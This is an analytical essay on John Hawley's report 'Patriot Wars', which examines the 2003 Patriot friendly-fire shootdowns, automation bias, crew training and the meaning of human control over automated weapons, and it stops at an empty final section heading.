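# John Hawley's "Patriot Wars" and the limits of human control over automated weapons

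## The Patriot system and the shootings of 2003

*Patriot Wars* is a short report by John K. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the Army's Patriot air defence system. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published it in January 2017 in a series on autonomy in weapons. It deals with two cases of friendly fire, which the military calls fratricide. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles brought down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the three airmen aboard. People were at the controls both times, but Hawley claims that their presence made little difference, because a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

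Whether Hawley is right depends partly on what happened in those two engagements, and his account differs from the official ones on some points.

### From radar track to launch

The Army built Patriot to shoot down aircraft and brought it into service in the early 1980s. Upgrades starting in 1988 let it also engage short-range ballistic missiles, and missile defense became its main role after the 1991 Gulf War.

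A Patriot battery needs about 90 soldiers, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, but only two to four of them control the firing. They work in the engagement control station, a truck-mounted cabin with two computer consoles. The radar and the six to eight launchers outside are unmanned. In the cabin, a tactical control officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement, a tactical control assistant enters the launch commands, and a communications operator keeps in touch with headquarters and the other batteries.

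Battalion headquarters has its own vehicle, the Information and Coordination Central. Staff there combine the batteries' data with information from higher command and pass engagement orders down. The tactical director, who gave the order that led to the F/A-18 being shot down, works there. In 2003 a US-led air operations centre in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence in the theatre, but the rules let a battery fire on its own authority in self-defence.

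An engagement starts when the radar picks up an object and the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position and movement. The software then uses features such as speed, height and angle of descent to classify the object as an aircraft, cruise missile, ballistic missile or anti-radiation missile. An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar's emissions, so when its symbol appears, the crew have reason to think they are the target.

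The battery also sends out an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. Coalition forces in Iraq used two versions, the unencrypted Mode 1 and the encrypted Mode 4. A reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Patriot's software also counted the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile, though this is much weaker evidence because a friendly jet with a broken transponder does not reply either.

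The crew see this only as an icon on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. In the decision cycle that Hawley sets out, people are supposed to add outside information, context and the rules of engagement at this point, because the computer lacks them. The decision to fire follows. An operator can still abort the missile after launch.

The crew can set the Patriot to one of two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it launches a missile only if an operator authorises the shot, which specialists call in-the-loop control. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is called on-the-loop or supervisory control. If the crew freeze or are looking elsewhere, the system will therefore still fire in automatic mode but not in semi-automatic mode.

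Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic logic from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in 1991 because Iraq's Scud missiles left them too little time to work through each step by hand. Each launcher can also be set to standby or ready, and a launcher on standby will not fire, whichever mode the battery is in.

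### The Tornado, 22 March

An RAF board of inquiry investigated the first shooting in parallel with the US Army, and the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the board's findings. The aircraft was the second of a pair returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. Ground crew had tested its IFF before engine start, and the airmen checked on the way home that the switches were set correctly. At 23:48 GMT on 22 March (02:48 on 23 March in Kuwait, which is why sources give both dates), the pilot had just begun his descent.

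A Patriot battery near the border was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its computer classed the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the symbol on the screen showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query, got no answer, and fired. Their missile struck the jet at 17,938 feet and instantly killed the pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams.

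The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It named eight contributory factors:

- The classification criteria in the Patriot computer covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a jet descending to land could meet them. The board wanted much tighter criteria that reflected the known threat from Iraq.
- The rules of engagement were too weak to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft under the wrong label.
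- Firing doctrine and training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had practised on generic threats, and too little on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms.
- The battery was operating "autonomously", by which the board meant on its own, with no reference to automation. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a nearby battery, and it lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
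- The battery's Mode 4 interrogator worked, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board thought the poor link to battalion might explain why.
- The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure of a kind that set off no warning in the cockpit.
- The return route took no account of where the Patriot batteries stood and which way their missiles pointed.
- The instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF were misleading.

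The board did not rank these, but it said that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the launch. It also said that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's flight path changed. According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the other Tornado had a working IFF, so a crew with the full air picture might have noticed that the supposed missile was flying with a friendly aircraft. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war, The Times reported in *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

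Investigators for US Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). They found no negligence by the crew, and nobody faced charges or discipline. Their account is consistent with the British findings but leaves out most of the factors that were the Army's responsibility.

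Sources disagree on how long the crew had to think. The British board put it at about a minute. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army report on how the service had handled the human side of the system's development, puts it at less than ten seconds. The Cove counts three minutes from the classification to the destruction of the aircraft. These figures may cover different intervals, since the three minutes must include the missile's flight, and Hawley gives his figure while discussing ballistic missiles, but the computer had not classed the Tornado as one. The difference matters because a crew could at least have tried the radio relay in a minute, but could barely have read the screen in ten seconds.

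The battery's mode is also somewhat uncertain. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who later wrote the preface to Hawley's report, states in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification and authorised the shot. The Ministry of Defence's account, in which the crew launched the missile after a decision, is consistent with this. Hawley's account is harder to reconcile with it. He writes that after the Tornado was shot down, units put their launchers on standby so that the system could "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that they had already been using that mode.

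Both accounts could be true. Hawley refers to a "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode". If crews could set automatic fire for ballistic missiles alone, a battery might have been on automatic for Scuds while still needing a person's approval to shoot at an anti-radiation missile. This is an inference, since Hawley does not say how the battery that shot down the Tornado had set its controls. On balance, though, the accounts suggest that a person approved this shot.

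### The F-16, 24 March

Less than two days later, a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16, and the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, the news agency AP reported at the time. The pilot had mistaken the signal for an enemy system's, according to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, which dates the incident to 25 March. The Patriot battery did not fire.

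### The F/A-18, 2 April

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted another check before any further launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Someone would then have to bring a launcher to ready before it could fire. This safeguard was in place when the second fatal shooting happened. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s near Karbala, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, when Patriot missiles hit his aircraft and killed him.

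Central Command released a summary of its investigation more than 20 months later, which The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's coordination centre, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the same aircraft, made the same mistake, and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report seemed to confirm the other, and the operators grew "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary did not explain how anyone could mistake a plane for a much faster missile.

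In Hawley's account, by contrast, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track that corresponded to neither a missile nor the jet. The tactical director at battalion responded with the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries below were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which the director either did not know or had forgotten. Only the launchers' standby status was preventing them from firing, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it came to ready. The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer type that destroys its target by hitting it and switches on its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found White's aircraft.

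The two versions disagree about what was on the screen and whether anyone meant to shoot. Neither is easy to confirm. Hawley and his colleagues had read documents from the boards of inquiry and interviewed people who knew the system, which makes their account more credible. Yet in his own 2007 report, Hawley still wrote that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is close to Central Command's account. Scharre gives the same story of the false track and the stray seeker, but he cites personal correspondence with Hawley for the seeker, so he is not an independent source on that point.

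False tracks were common that spring. CBS News quotes an Army report of "spurious" ballistic missiles at Patriot sites across the theatre. Robert Riggs, a television reporter travelling with the batteries, told the network that some of these targets did not exist and others were mislabelled friendly aircraft, so his evidence fits either account.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, offers a possible middle explanation, drawing on work by Theodore Postol of MIT. It describes "ghost tracks", which could occur when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft. Their pulses could then produce a false ballistic missile trajectory, so there would have been a real jet behind the false track. Postol called his paper an informed guess, so this explanation is best treated as tentative.

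The order in Central Command's summary may be the command to go to ready, described by its effect. Hawley himself calls that command "tantamount to an order to engage". The accounts also differ on discipline. Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted, whereas Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director.

If Hawley and Scharre are right about the order, the two shootings went wrong in different ways. A person looked at a wrong classification and approved the shot at the Tornado, whereas nobody approved the one at the F/A-18. An order meant as preparation released a launch that the automatic mode had already authorised, so the step that commanders had added as a safeguard set off the shot.

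### Two of eleven, or three of twelve

Sources give two different fratricide rates for Patriot in 2003. Hawley's 2007 report counts eleven engagements by US units, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* also claims nine interceptions out of nine, although the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, would vouch for only eight and possibly a ninth. CBS News and *Machine Failing* count twelve engagements, three of them with friendly aircraft, or 25 per cent. The additional case is the F-16, which the Patriot never fired at, so the lower figure is a better measure of how often the system shot at its own side.

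Two of the Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of eighteen per cent that the Army's own investigators called unacceptable. Scharre compares this with the 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in airspace watched by some sixty Patriot batteries. Two is a very small share of all the occasions on which a Patriot could have hit a friendly aircraft. Sorties are the sensible measure of a pilot's risk on a flight. Engagements are a better measure of whether crews could tell a bad shot from a good one, but eleven is a small sample, and it leaves out every time a crew held fire. Neither count records episodes like the one Riggs saw in a command post, when a technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst in shouting "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

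## Hawley's argument that the crews did not really control the weapon

The shootings did not surprise Hawley, and he told his director so in 2004. He had been an air defence officer, working with the older Nike Hercules and Hawk missiles, and had earned a doctorate in psychology before he came to Patriot in the late 1970s. He then worked on development studies for the system until the Army fielded it in 1984. In the 2017 report, which he calls "a mostly personal story", he writes that his years with Patriot made him less optimistic about automated weapons.

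Hawley argues that the Army gave crews an automatic mode that did not suit their job, came to trust it too much, and trained the crews so narrowly that they could not tell when it was wrong. An operator in that position can choose whether to press the button but has no good basis for the choice.

### An automatic mode from a different war

Hawley traces the problem to Safeguard, a nuclear missile defence system. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that Patriot had inherited Safeguard's control logic. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer ran the battle. That was reasonable for a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would accept almost any risk. Patriot monitors the lower airspace, which is more cluttered, so its computer has many more chances to misidentify an object.

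Hawley calls Patriot's rules "brittle" for this setting. A brittle program handles the cases its rules were written for but fails in unusual or ambiguous ones. The descending Tornado was such a case, and the software had no way to detect that the aircraft's label was odd.

Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing. It gave crews few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for places where an operator can influence what the system does next, even though people are supposed to handle the ambiguous cases.

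An earlier report, *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), gives a better idea of what was missing. It described an Army-funded simulator for studying how people and computers might share control. Hawley imagined a Patriot that its crew could set anywhere between the semi-automatic and automatic modes. For example, operators might identify tracks almost by hand, then leave the engagement to the computer once they had decided what each object was. The money ran out before anyone finished the simulator.

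In the same report, Hawley criticized semi-automatic mode. His criticism matters for the Tornado because a person probably approved that shot. In semi-automatic mode, operators had to make a series of keyboard entries and switch actions in response to the computer's decisions. Hawley compared this to making operators keep a log book to stay alert, because they can write the entries without thinking about what they mean. He wrote that "positive control implies considerably more than perfunctory participation", but decision makers see a person pressing keys and assume that the person is in charge.

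### Trust after 1991

Hawley's early studies had supported the case against using automatic mode on aircraft, and the Army kept to that view until the 1991 Gulf War. Scientists have disputed how many Scuds Patriot hit. Hawley does not take a side, because his argument requires only that the Army believed Patriot had succeeded. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and Hawley thinks the Army's self-congratulation turned into complacency.

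Operational tests showed that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. According to Hawley's 2007 report, developers did not fully fix the problem, and operator training did not cover it. Everyone assumed, without testing, that the crews would catch the computer's mistakes.

The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less, which made it less likely that they could control the weapon. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) report the training times in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. A new American officer could qualify as a tactical control officer in about eight months. An enlisted soldier could qualify as a tactical control assistant in about nine months, and more than half of the 19-week course covered maintenance. Israel took at least 31 months to qualify an officer for the same job on the same system, and the US civil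 aviation authority took 28 to 40 months to qualify an air traffic controller.

The American figures are estimates from conversations with experts, and the comparison covers only time spent, not whether Israeli crews make fewer mistakes. Still, according to research that Hawley and his colleagues cite, becoming an entry-level expert takes a minimum of about two years of full-time practice, and eight months is well short of that.

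### Watching a machine that is usually right

Hawley became involved in 2004 through an email from Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas. Vane wanted to know how to make crews vigilant at the right moment in a job that was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching attentively for something that rarely happens, and people are bad at it. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) cites research in which even highly motivated operators struggled to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Automation creates more of this work because it takes away the tasks that kept operators busy and leaves them to monitor the computer.

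It also weakens their situation awareness, which means knowing what is around them, what it means and what it is likely to do next. An operator who works each track by hand builds up this picture along the way, but one who has only been watching must build it in a hurry when something goes wrong. Hawley interprets Vane's "one minute of panic" as this hurried effort. The computer can make it harder, because it filters what appears on the screen and may leave out the details that would show it was wrong.

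Skills also fade. Airline pilots who rely heavily on autopilot get worse at flying by hand, and Hawley expects the same of anyone who supervises a machine for long enough. Simulators help, but an instructor cannot simulate a fault that nobody has discovered yet.

Finally, people stop checking a machine that is nearly always right. Hawley calls this "automation misuse" in his 2017 report, and uses the narrower term "automation bias" in his 2007 report and in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). He defines both in almost the same words, as unwarranted over-reliance on automation, but the earlier pieces explain in more detail how it happens: operators monitor less carefully and lean towards whatever the computer recommends. Better automation can make the problem worse, because crews get even less practice at doubting it.

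Lack of vigilance in the strict sense explains little about the Tornado shooting, because the Patriot crew were not dozing and if anything reacted too fast. Automation bias fits much better, since they seem to have taken the computer's label at face value.

If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 case is right, the tactical director lacked situation awareness about the Army's own weapon, because he or she did not have the batteries' automatic mode in mind. Hawley's 1994 report had mentioned this danger, citing another researcher's warning that operators easily lose track of which mode a system is in. He raised it as an objection to his own proposal, which would have given operators more modes to track.

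### "A warm body"

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system". He had been more careful in Armed Forces Journal, where he wrote that poor training and extensive automation "can result in" such a system. He does not explain why he later dropped the qualification.

The claim sounds odd for the Tornado, where someone probably had to authorise the shot. Hawley and colleagues reproduce a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that helps to explain it. At step one the computer offers no help, and at step ten it ignores the operator. Patriot's semi-automatic mode sits at about step five, where the computer acts if the operator approves. Its automatic mode is at about step six, where the operator has a limited time to veto. Hawley is concerned with whether operators are able to use the authority that the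 scale describes. If a crew approves everything the computer recommends, step five works much like step ten, because the computer's choice is carried out either way.

Training by drill makes this more likely. Hawley and colleagues describe the training before 2003 as seeing X and doing Y, with little judgement involved. In the 2017 report, Hawley adds that a crew trained this way is brittle in the same sense as the software. This is probably his best point. A second check is useful when it catches mistakes that the first one misses, but a crew that follows fixed rules is likely to be fooled by the same unusual cases as a computer that does.

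American policy was supposed to prevent this by requiring "positive human control" of such weapons. Hawley complains that nobody ever clearly defined the term, so officials could say they had met the requirement even if control meant "not much more than having a warm body" at the console.

Under the definition Hawley and his colleagues offered in 2006, a person has positive control only if the decision to shoot or hold fire comes from conscious problem solving, not from simply going along with the computer. The approval of the Tornado shot would probably fail this test. But the test is hard to apply, because an outside observer can't tell whether a crew that agreed with the computer thought carefully first.

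### The 2004 assessment

Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, which led to the Patriot Vigilance Project. In the summer and autumn of 2004, Hawley's team read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train and operate. They briefed Vane that October.

Their explanation starts with what they call "undisciplined automation". Designers automated whatever they could, and users adopted the result, without enough thought about the people who would have to run it. Operators were left with the tasks the computer could not do, and few people asked what those tasks were, whether anyone could reasonably perform them, or how to train for them.

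Several things made this worse. The software had weaknesses that the Army did not face up to, and the Army had what its own board of inquiry called a "fascination with and blind faith in technology". Training emphasised what the board called "rote drills" over high-level judgement, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. The team believed that these conditions had already made the crews likely to rely too much on the computer by the time the war began.

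Over 25 years, Patriot gradually changed from a weapon that people operated to one that they supervised, while training and staffing stayed much the same. The board concluded that the system was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

The team's main recommendations were to rethink the operators' role so that soldiers really make the firing decisions, and to develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions. Its full report is classified, but according to SpaceNews, a public summary found that Patriot had too much autonomy in Iraq and that this likely contributed to the shootings. The summary also listed poor identification systems and the failure to combine data from different sensors as causes, which have little to do with the crews' state of mind.

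*Operation Iraqi Freedom*, an Army information paper from September 2003, also offers some earlier support. It lists training and the poor fit between different systems as possible contributors to friendly fire. It came out more than a year before Hawley's team briefed Vane, so it was not based on their assessment.

### Why Hawley does not blame the crews

If the crews had no real control, it makes little sense to blame them, and Hawley mostly does not. They did what the Army had trained them to do and what their commanders encouraged. He traces the mistakes back years, to the designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders who created the situation.

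This is why he objected when the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. The board believed there was enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this an obvious example of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easy to foresee once you know it.

Hawley may be right, but it is hard to judge because he does not say what the evidence was. If a clear warning was on the screen, someone had a chance to stop the missile, and human control was more than nominal. Hawley would probably answer that information on a screen is little use to someone who has only seconds to make sense of it. That depends on how many seconds the crew had and how clear the warning was, and he does not specify either.

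### What Hawley would do instead

Hawley still thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. A crew that tried to approve each shot could not keep up, and one that trusted the system too little would interfere with it.

The response to the second shooting went too far in the other direction. The Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so Hawley thinks the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles.

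Hawley borrows a phrase for the position this leaves crews in, the "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and fully reliable automation. The computer is not good enough to work alone, but it does so much of the work that people struggle to step in when it fails. He expects weapons to stay there for the foreseeable future, and sets three requirements for using them prudently:

- Users must accept that the system can be wrong. They should build up trust through experience, and learn in which situations it deserves that trust. Before 2003, the Army told crews to trust Patriot without question.
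- Crews need real expertise, which comes from long practice on difficult cases with good feedback. Passing a set of drills is not enough.
- Developers should test designs with users early and revise them. The Pentagon usually fixes its requirements at the start and leaves most serious testing until the design is nearly finished, when it is too late to change much.

The third, changing how the military develops systems, may be the hardest. Hawley calls it "an even more daunting challenge" than getting people and automation to work together.

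### How far the evidence supports him

Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from Hawley. He wrote or co-wrote the reports of 1994, 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2017 and the 2011 article, so their agreement adds little support. Some of the most damaging phrases about training and blind faith come from classified inquiry reports, which outsiders cannot read in context. His quotations also vary slightly. In 2007 he quotes Vane complaining of "absolute trust in automation", but in 2011 he gives the milder phrase "unwarranted trust in automation".

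Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had got into a position where such incidents were "almost inevitable", and did not want the details of each shooting examined again. He already suspected a lack of vigilance and too much trust in the computer. The team's explanation is therefore broad. The team makes a good case that the crews were badly placed to catch an error, but does not try to show that better crews would have caught these two errors.

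Hawley's claim to have foreseen the problem is hard to check. He wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in 1992, and he recalls an investigator telling him years later that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in Iraq. The Army did not publish the paper until 2005, after he and two colleagues had revised it to take account of the shootings, so readers cannot tell how much of the published version dates from 1992.

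The 1994 report is better evidence, since it predates the war by nine years. It warns that operators would lose situation awareness and skill, and that their approval might mean little. But it mostly predicts that they would notice problems late and respond slowly, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado responded quickly to a threat that did not exist. Hawley was right that human control was weak, but less accurate about how that weakness would lead to errors. He concedes much the same in 2017, when he writes that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error but poor at predicting when they will occur or how many there will be.

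Training is the biggest difficulty. Hawley blames the shootings largely on poor training and calls for much more of it. Yet he also writes that he is "no longer sure" what adequate training for this work would be, and that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". In 2006, he and his colleagues had already doubted whether even well-prepared operators could judge when to trust the computer.

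Both views can be true if training helps but not enough. There is some reason to think it helps. The 2005 paper cites research in which experts kept track of a situation with less effort than novices and recovered faster after an interruption. The British inquiry thought that the Tornado's label would probably have been corrected if the crew had waited, and a crew who had learned to doubt the computer might have done so.

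What the argument proves depends heavily on how much training helps. If enough training would give a crew real control, the shootings mainly count against the way the Army prepared its soldiers. If no realistic amount would, they count against having people supervise such weapons at all. The events of 2003 cannot settle this, because there were no highly trained American crews to compare with the ones who fired.

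## Other explanations of the shootings, and what the later tests showed

Because there are no better trained crews for comparison, the case for Hawley's explanation depends partly on how well the alternatives explain the shootings. Other people who studied them blamed the identification equipment, the way the Pentagon buys software, or the complexity of the whole system. Most accept that the crews trusted the computer too much, but they disagree about how much difference greater scepticism would have made.

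### Forty-one thousand friendly flights

A Defense Science Board task force (2005) studied Patriot's performance in Iraq. It judged the missile defence a "substantial success" but also found several shortfalls that contributed to the friendly fire.

The task force started with identification friend or foe (IFF). The encrypted Mode 4 system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had ever found the will to fix it. Air defence systems also shared too little information. Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the AWACS radar aircraft did not yet have the links to exchange data and match up their tracks, though people tended to assume they did, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

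The task force also criticised how the Army operated Patriot. The protocol was largely automatic, and crews learned to trust the software. This would make sense under heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in thirty days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even a very accurate computer can produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that Patriot detects all nine missiles and mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile. That produces about four false missiles, so about 69 per cent of the tracks labelled as missiles are real missiles. If it mistakes one sortie in 2,000, there are about twenty false missiles and the share falls to 31 per cent. The computer would still identify 99.95 per cent of friendly flights correctly, but a crew that believed every missile label would be wrong more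 often than not.

The true error rate is hard to estimate. Two aircraft shot down in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,500, but this counts only the mistakes that ended in a launch. It also treats each flight as one chance of error, when several batteries might detect the same aircraft many times. The task force estimated that friendly aircraft could have been observed millions of times.

Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems, so any track labeled as one was mislabeled. The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have known this, but planners knew something about Iraq's weapons, which is why the British board wanted narrower criteria.

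The task force's findings are useful partly because they were largely independent of Hawley's work. It finished in June 2004, about four months before his team briefed Vane, and its list of briefings includes Raytheon and the Army's Inspector General but not his laboratory. It still concluded that crews had learned to trust the software in conditions that did not suit it. It also noted that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

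Poor IFF explains the shooting of the Tornado better than that of the F/A-18. The British board found that a Mode 4 reply would have saved the Tornado. If Hawley is right that the track in the F/A-18 case didn't correspond to any aircraft, a reply from White's jet would not have changed the track's label.

The task force wanted better identification, through a fix for Mode 4 and safe return corridors for aircraft. It did not see this as a substitute for human control, so it also wanted operators to be more involved, with new software, displays and training to support them.

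### Software that users saw too late

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding points to an earlier cause, the way the Pentagon buys software. He blames the "waterfall" process, which runs one way from fixed requirements to late testing and which Hawley also criticises.

Ding argues that this makes accidents more likely because developers design awkward controls, fail to anticipate how soldiers will use the system, and leave known faults in place when it is too late to fix them. Hawley told him about an early Patriot interface so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army had already paid for the interface and fielded it anyway.

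Ding's clearest example is the failure to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991 and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in Patriot's software had grown as the system ran for a long time without a restart, so it tracked the missile less precisely. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The crews could have told them that this happened.

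Much of Ding's evidence about the 2003 shootings comes from Hawley's reports and a 2022 interview with him. Ding and Hawley differ more in emphasis than on facts. Hawley gives training at least as much attention as late testing, while Ding thinks relying on operators to adapt deals with the danger too late in the process.

His theory is less convincing on identification friend or foe (IFF). He blames the poor identification on technology that Raytheon developed, and traces that failure to the way the Army bought Patriot. But better Patriot software would not have fixed the most likely fault, which the Ministry of Defence reported was in the Tornado's power supply. The ministry also reported that the battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working.

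The broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles are a better example. Ding suggests that if developers had worked more closely with users, they might have built software that crews could adapt to the local threat. But the software may already have been adaptable. In a 2013 MIT master's thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy writes that the crew could have typed in narrower criteria if battalion headquarters had told them to. The battery had no data link, but headquarters could have sent the instruction by voice through the neighbouring battery. If McCarthy is right, the problem was at least as much a failure of command as of software design.

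### Complexity, and the Navy's record

Scharre explains the shootings with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that some systems are so complex that nobody can predict all the ways their parts might interact. If the parts are also tightly coupled, a failure in one spreads to others before anyone can step in. Accidents in such a system may be rare, but they are inevitable over a long enough period.

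The failures behind the Tornado shooting were probably less independent than Scharre suggests. He describes three separate safeguards failing at once: the computer's classification, the IFF and the human operator. But Patriot's software counted the missing IFF reply as evidence of a missile, so the fault in the jet also helped cause the misclassification, which the operator then relied on.

To take invented numbers, if three independent checks each miss one error in a hundred, all three will miss the same error only once in a million, but if each check simply follows the one before it, all three could fail about once in a hundred. The shooting down of the Tornado may therefore have been much more likely than three independent failures would be. Ding adds that the misclassification was no surprise, since testers had found the problem before the war.

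The F/A-18 shootdown fits better, at least in Hawley and Scharre's version. Interference produced a false missile track, an order meant only as preparation set off a launch, and the interceptor's seeker then probably found a jet that nobody had aimed at. Probably no one could have predicted that combination.

A more hopeful body of research looks at "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous, complex systems for years with few accidents. They train people thoroughly, watch for small errors and learn from near misses. Scharre's example is the US submarine force, which lost sixteen submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. The Navy then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict safety programme covering design, materials and testing. By 2003 it had lost only one more submarine, which the programme had not certified.

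Hawley writes that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. Scharre doubts that the submarine force's methods would work across many kinds of unit and many countries.

The Navy's Aegis system offers a closer comparison. Like Patriot, it can identify aircraft and missiles and fire at them without human input. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a Georgetown University study, compares how the Army and Navy used this ability. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each track, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode.

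The Navy's caution did not prevent a much deadlier mistake in 1988, when the USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. Ding partly blames the display, which did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to work that out during a fight by comparing readings taken at different times.

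Navy doctrine might not have saved the Tornado either. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 training manual that warned sailors that IFF equipment could malfunction, but the same passage told them to assume a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct reply. The comparison shows that two organisations can put very different amounts of trust in similar machines, but not that the Navy's approach was safer, because Kahn and colleagues compare only a few accidents and give no figures for how often each service's crews made the right decision.

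### Would a better crew have held fire?

Ding thinks more experienced operators probably could not have reduced the risk much, because the identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. He cites the Ministry of Defence summary for this, but it partly supports the opposite view.

The British board thought the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute to decide whether to fire. McCarthy argues that this was too short to check with battalion over the voice relay. Without a data link or the Mode 1 codes, the crew had little information beyond what was on their own screen.

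But the board thought that the computer would probably have changed the label as the jet's path changed, so the crew only had to wait. That is much easier than working out that the track was a Tornado, which is the task Ding has in mind. McCarthy agrees that time was short but still recommends training crews to recognise how different objects fly so that they can override a wrong classification.

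However, the board did not specify how long the crew would have needed to wait, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. Doctrine also told crews to engage early, and a highly skilled crew that followed it might have fired just as quickly. Better training would therefore have had to come with different instructions about when to doubt the computer. With both, a crew would have had a fair chance of sparing the Tornado. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would also have helped, but that depended on communications equipment the crew lacked, not on the crew's skill.

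The F/A-18 shooting is different because, in Hawley's account, nobody decided to fire, so good judgement about the target would not have helped at that point. The shooting could have been prevented if the tactical director had remembered that the batteries were in automatic mode, or if somebody at a battery had pointed this out before bringing a launcher to ready. More expert people might have done so. A control that prevented accidental firing would also have worked, without relying on anyone's memory.

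In Central Command's version, people did believe that they were shooting at a missile. A more expert crew might have asked why it was flying so slowly. More shared information would not necessarily have helped, since a second battery's report made everyone more confident in the first battery's mistake. Another Patriot radar may well make the same error, so it makes more sense to combine data from different kinds of sensor, as the task force hoped to do. An AWACS crew, for example, might have recognized the jet that both batteries mistook for a missile.

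### What the Army changed

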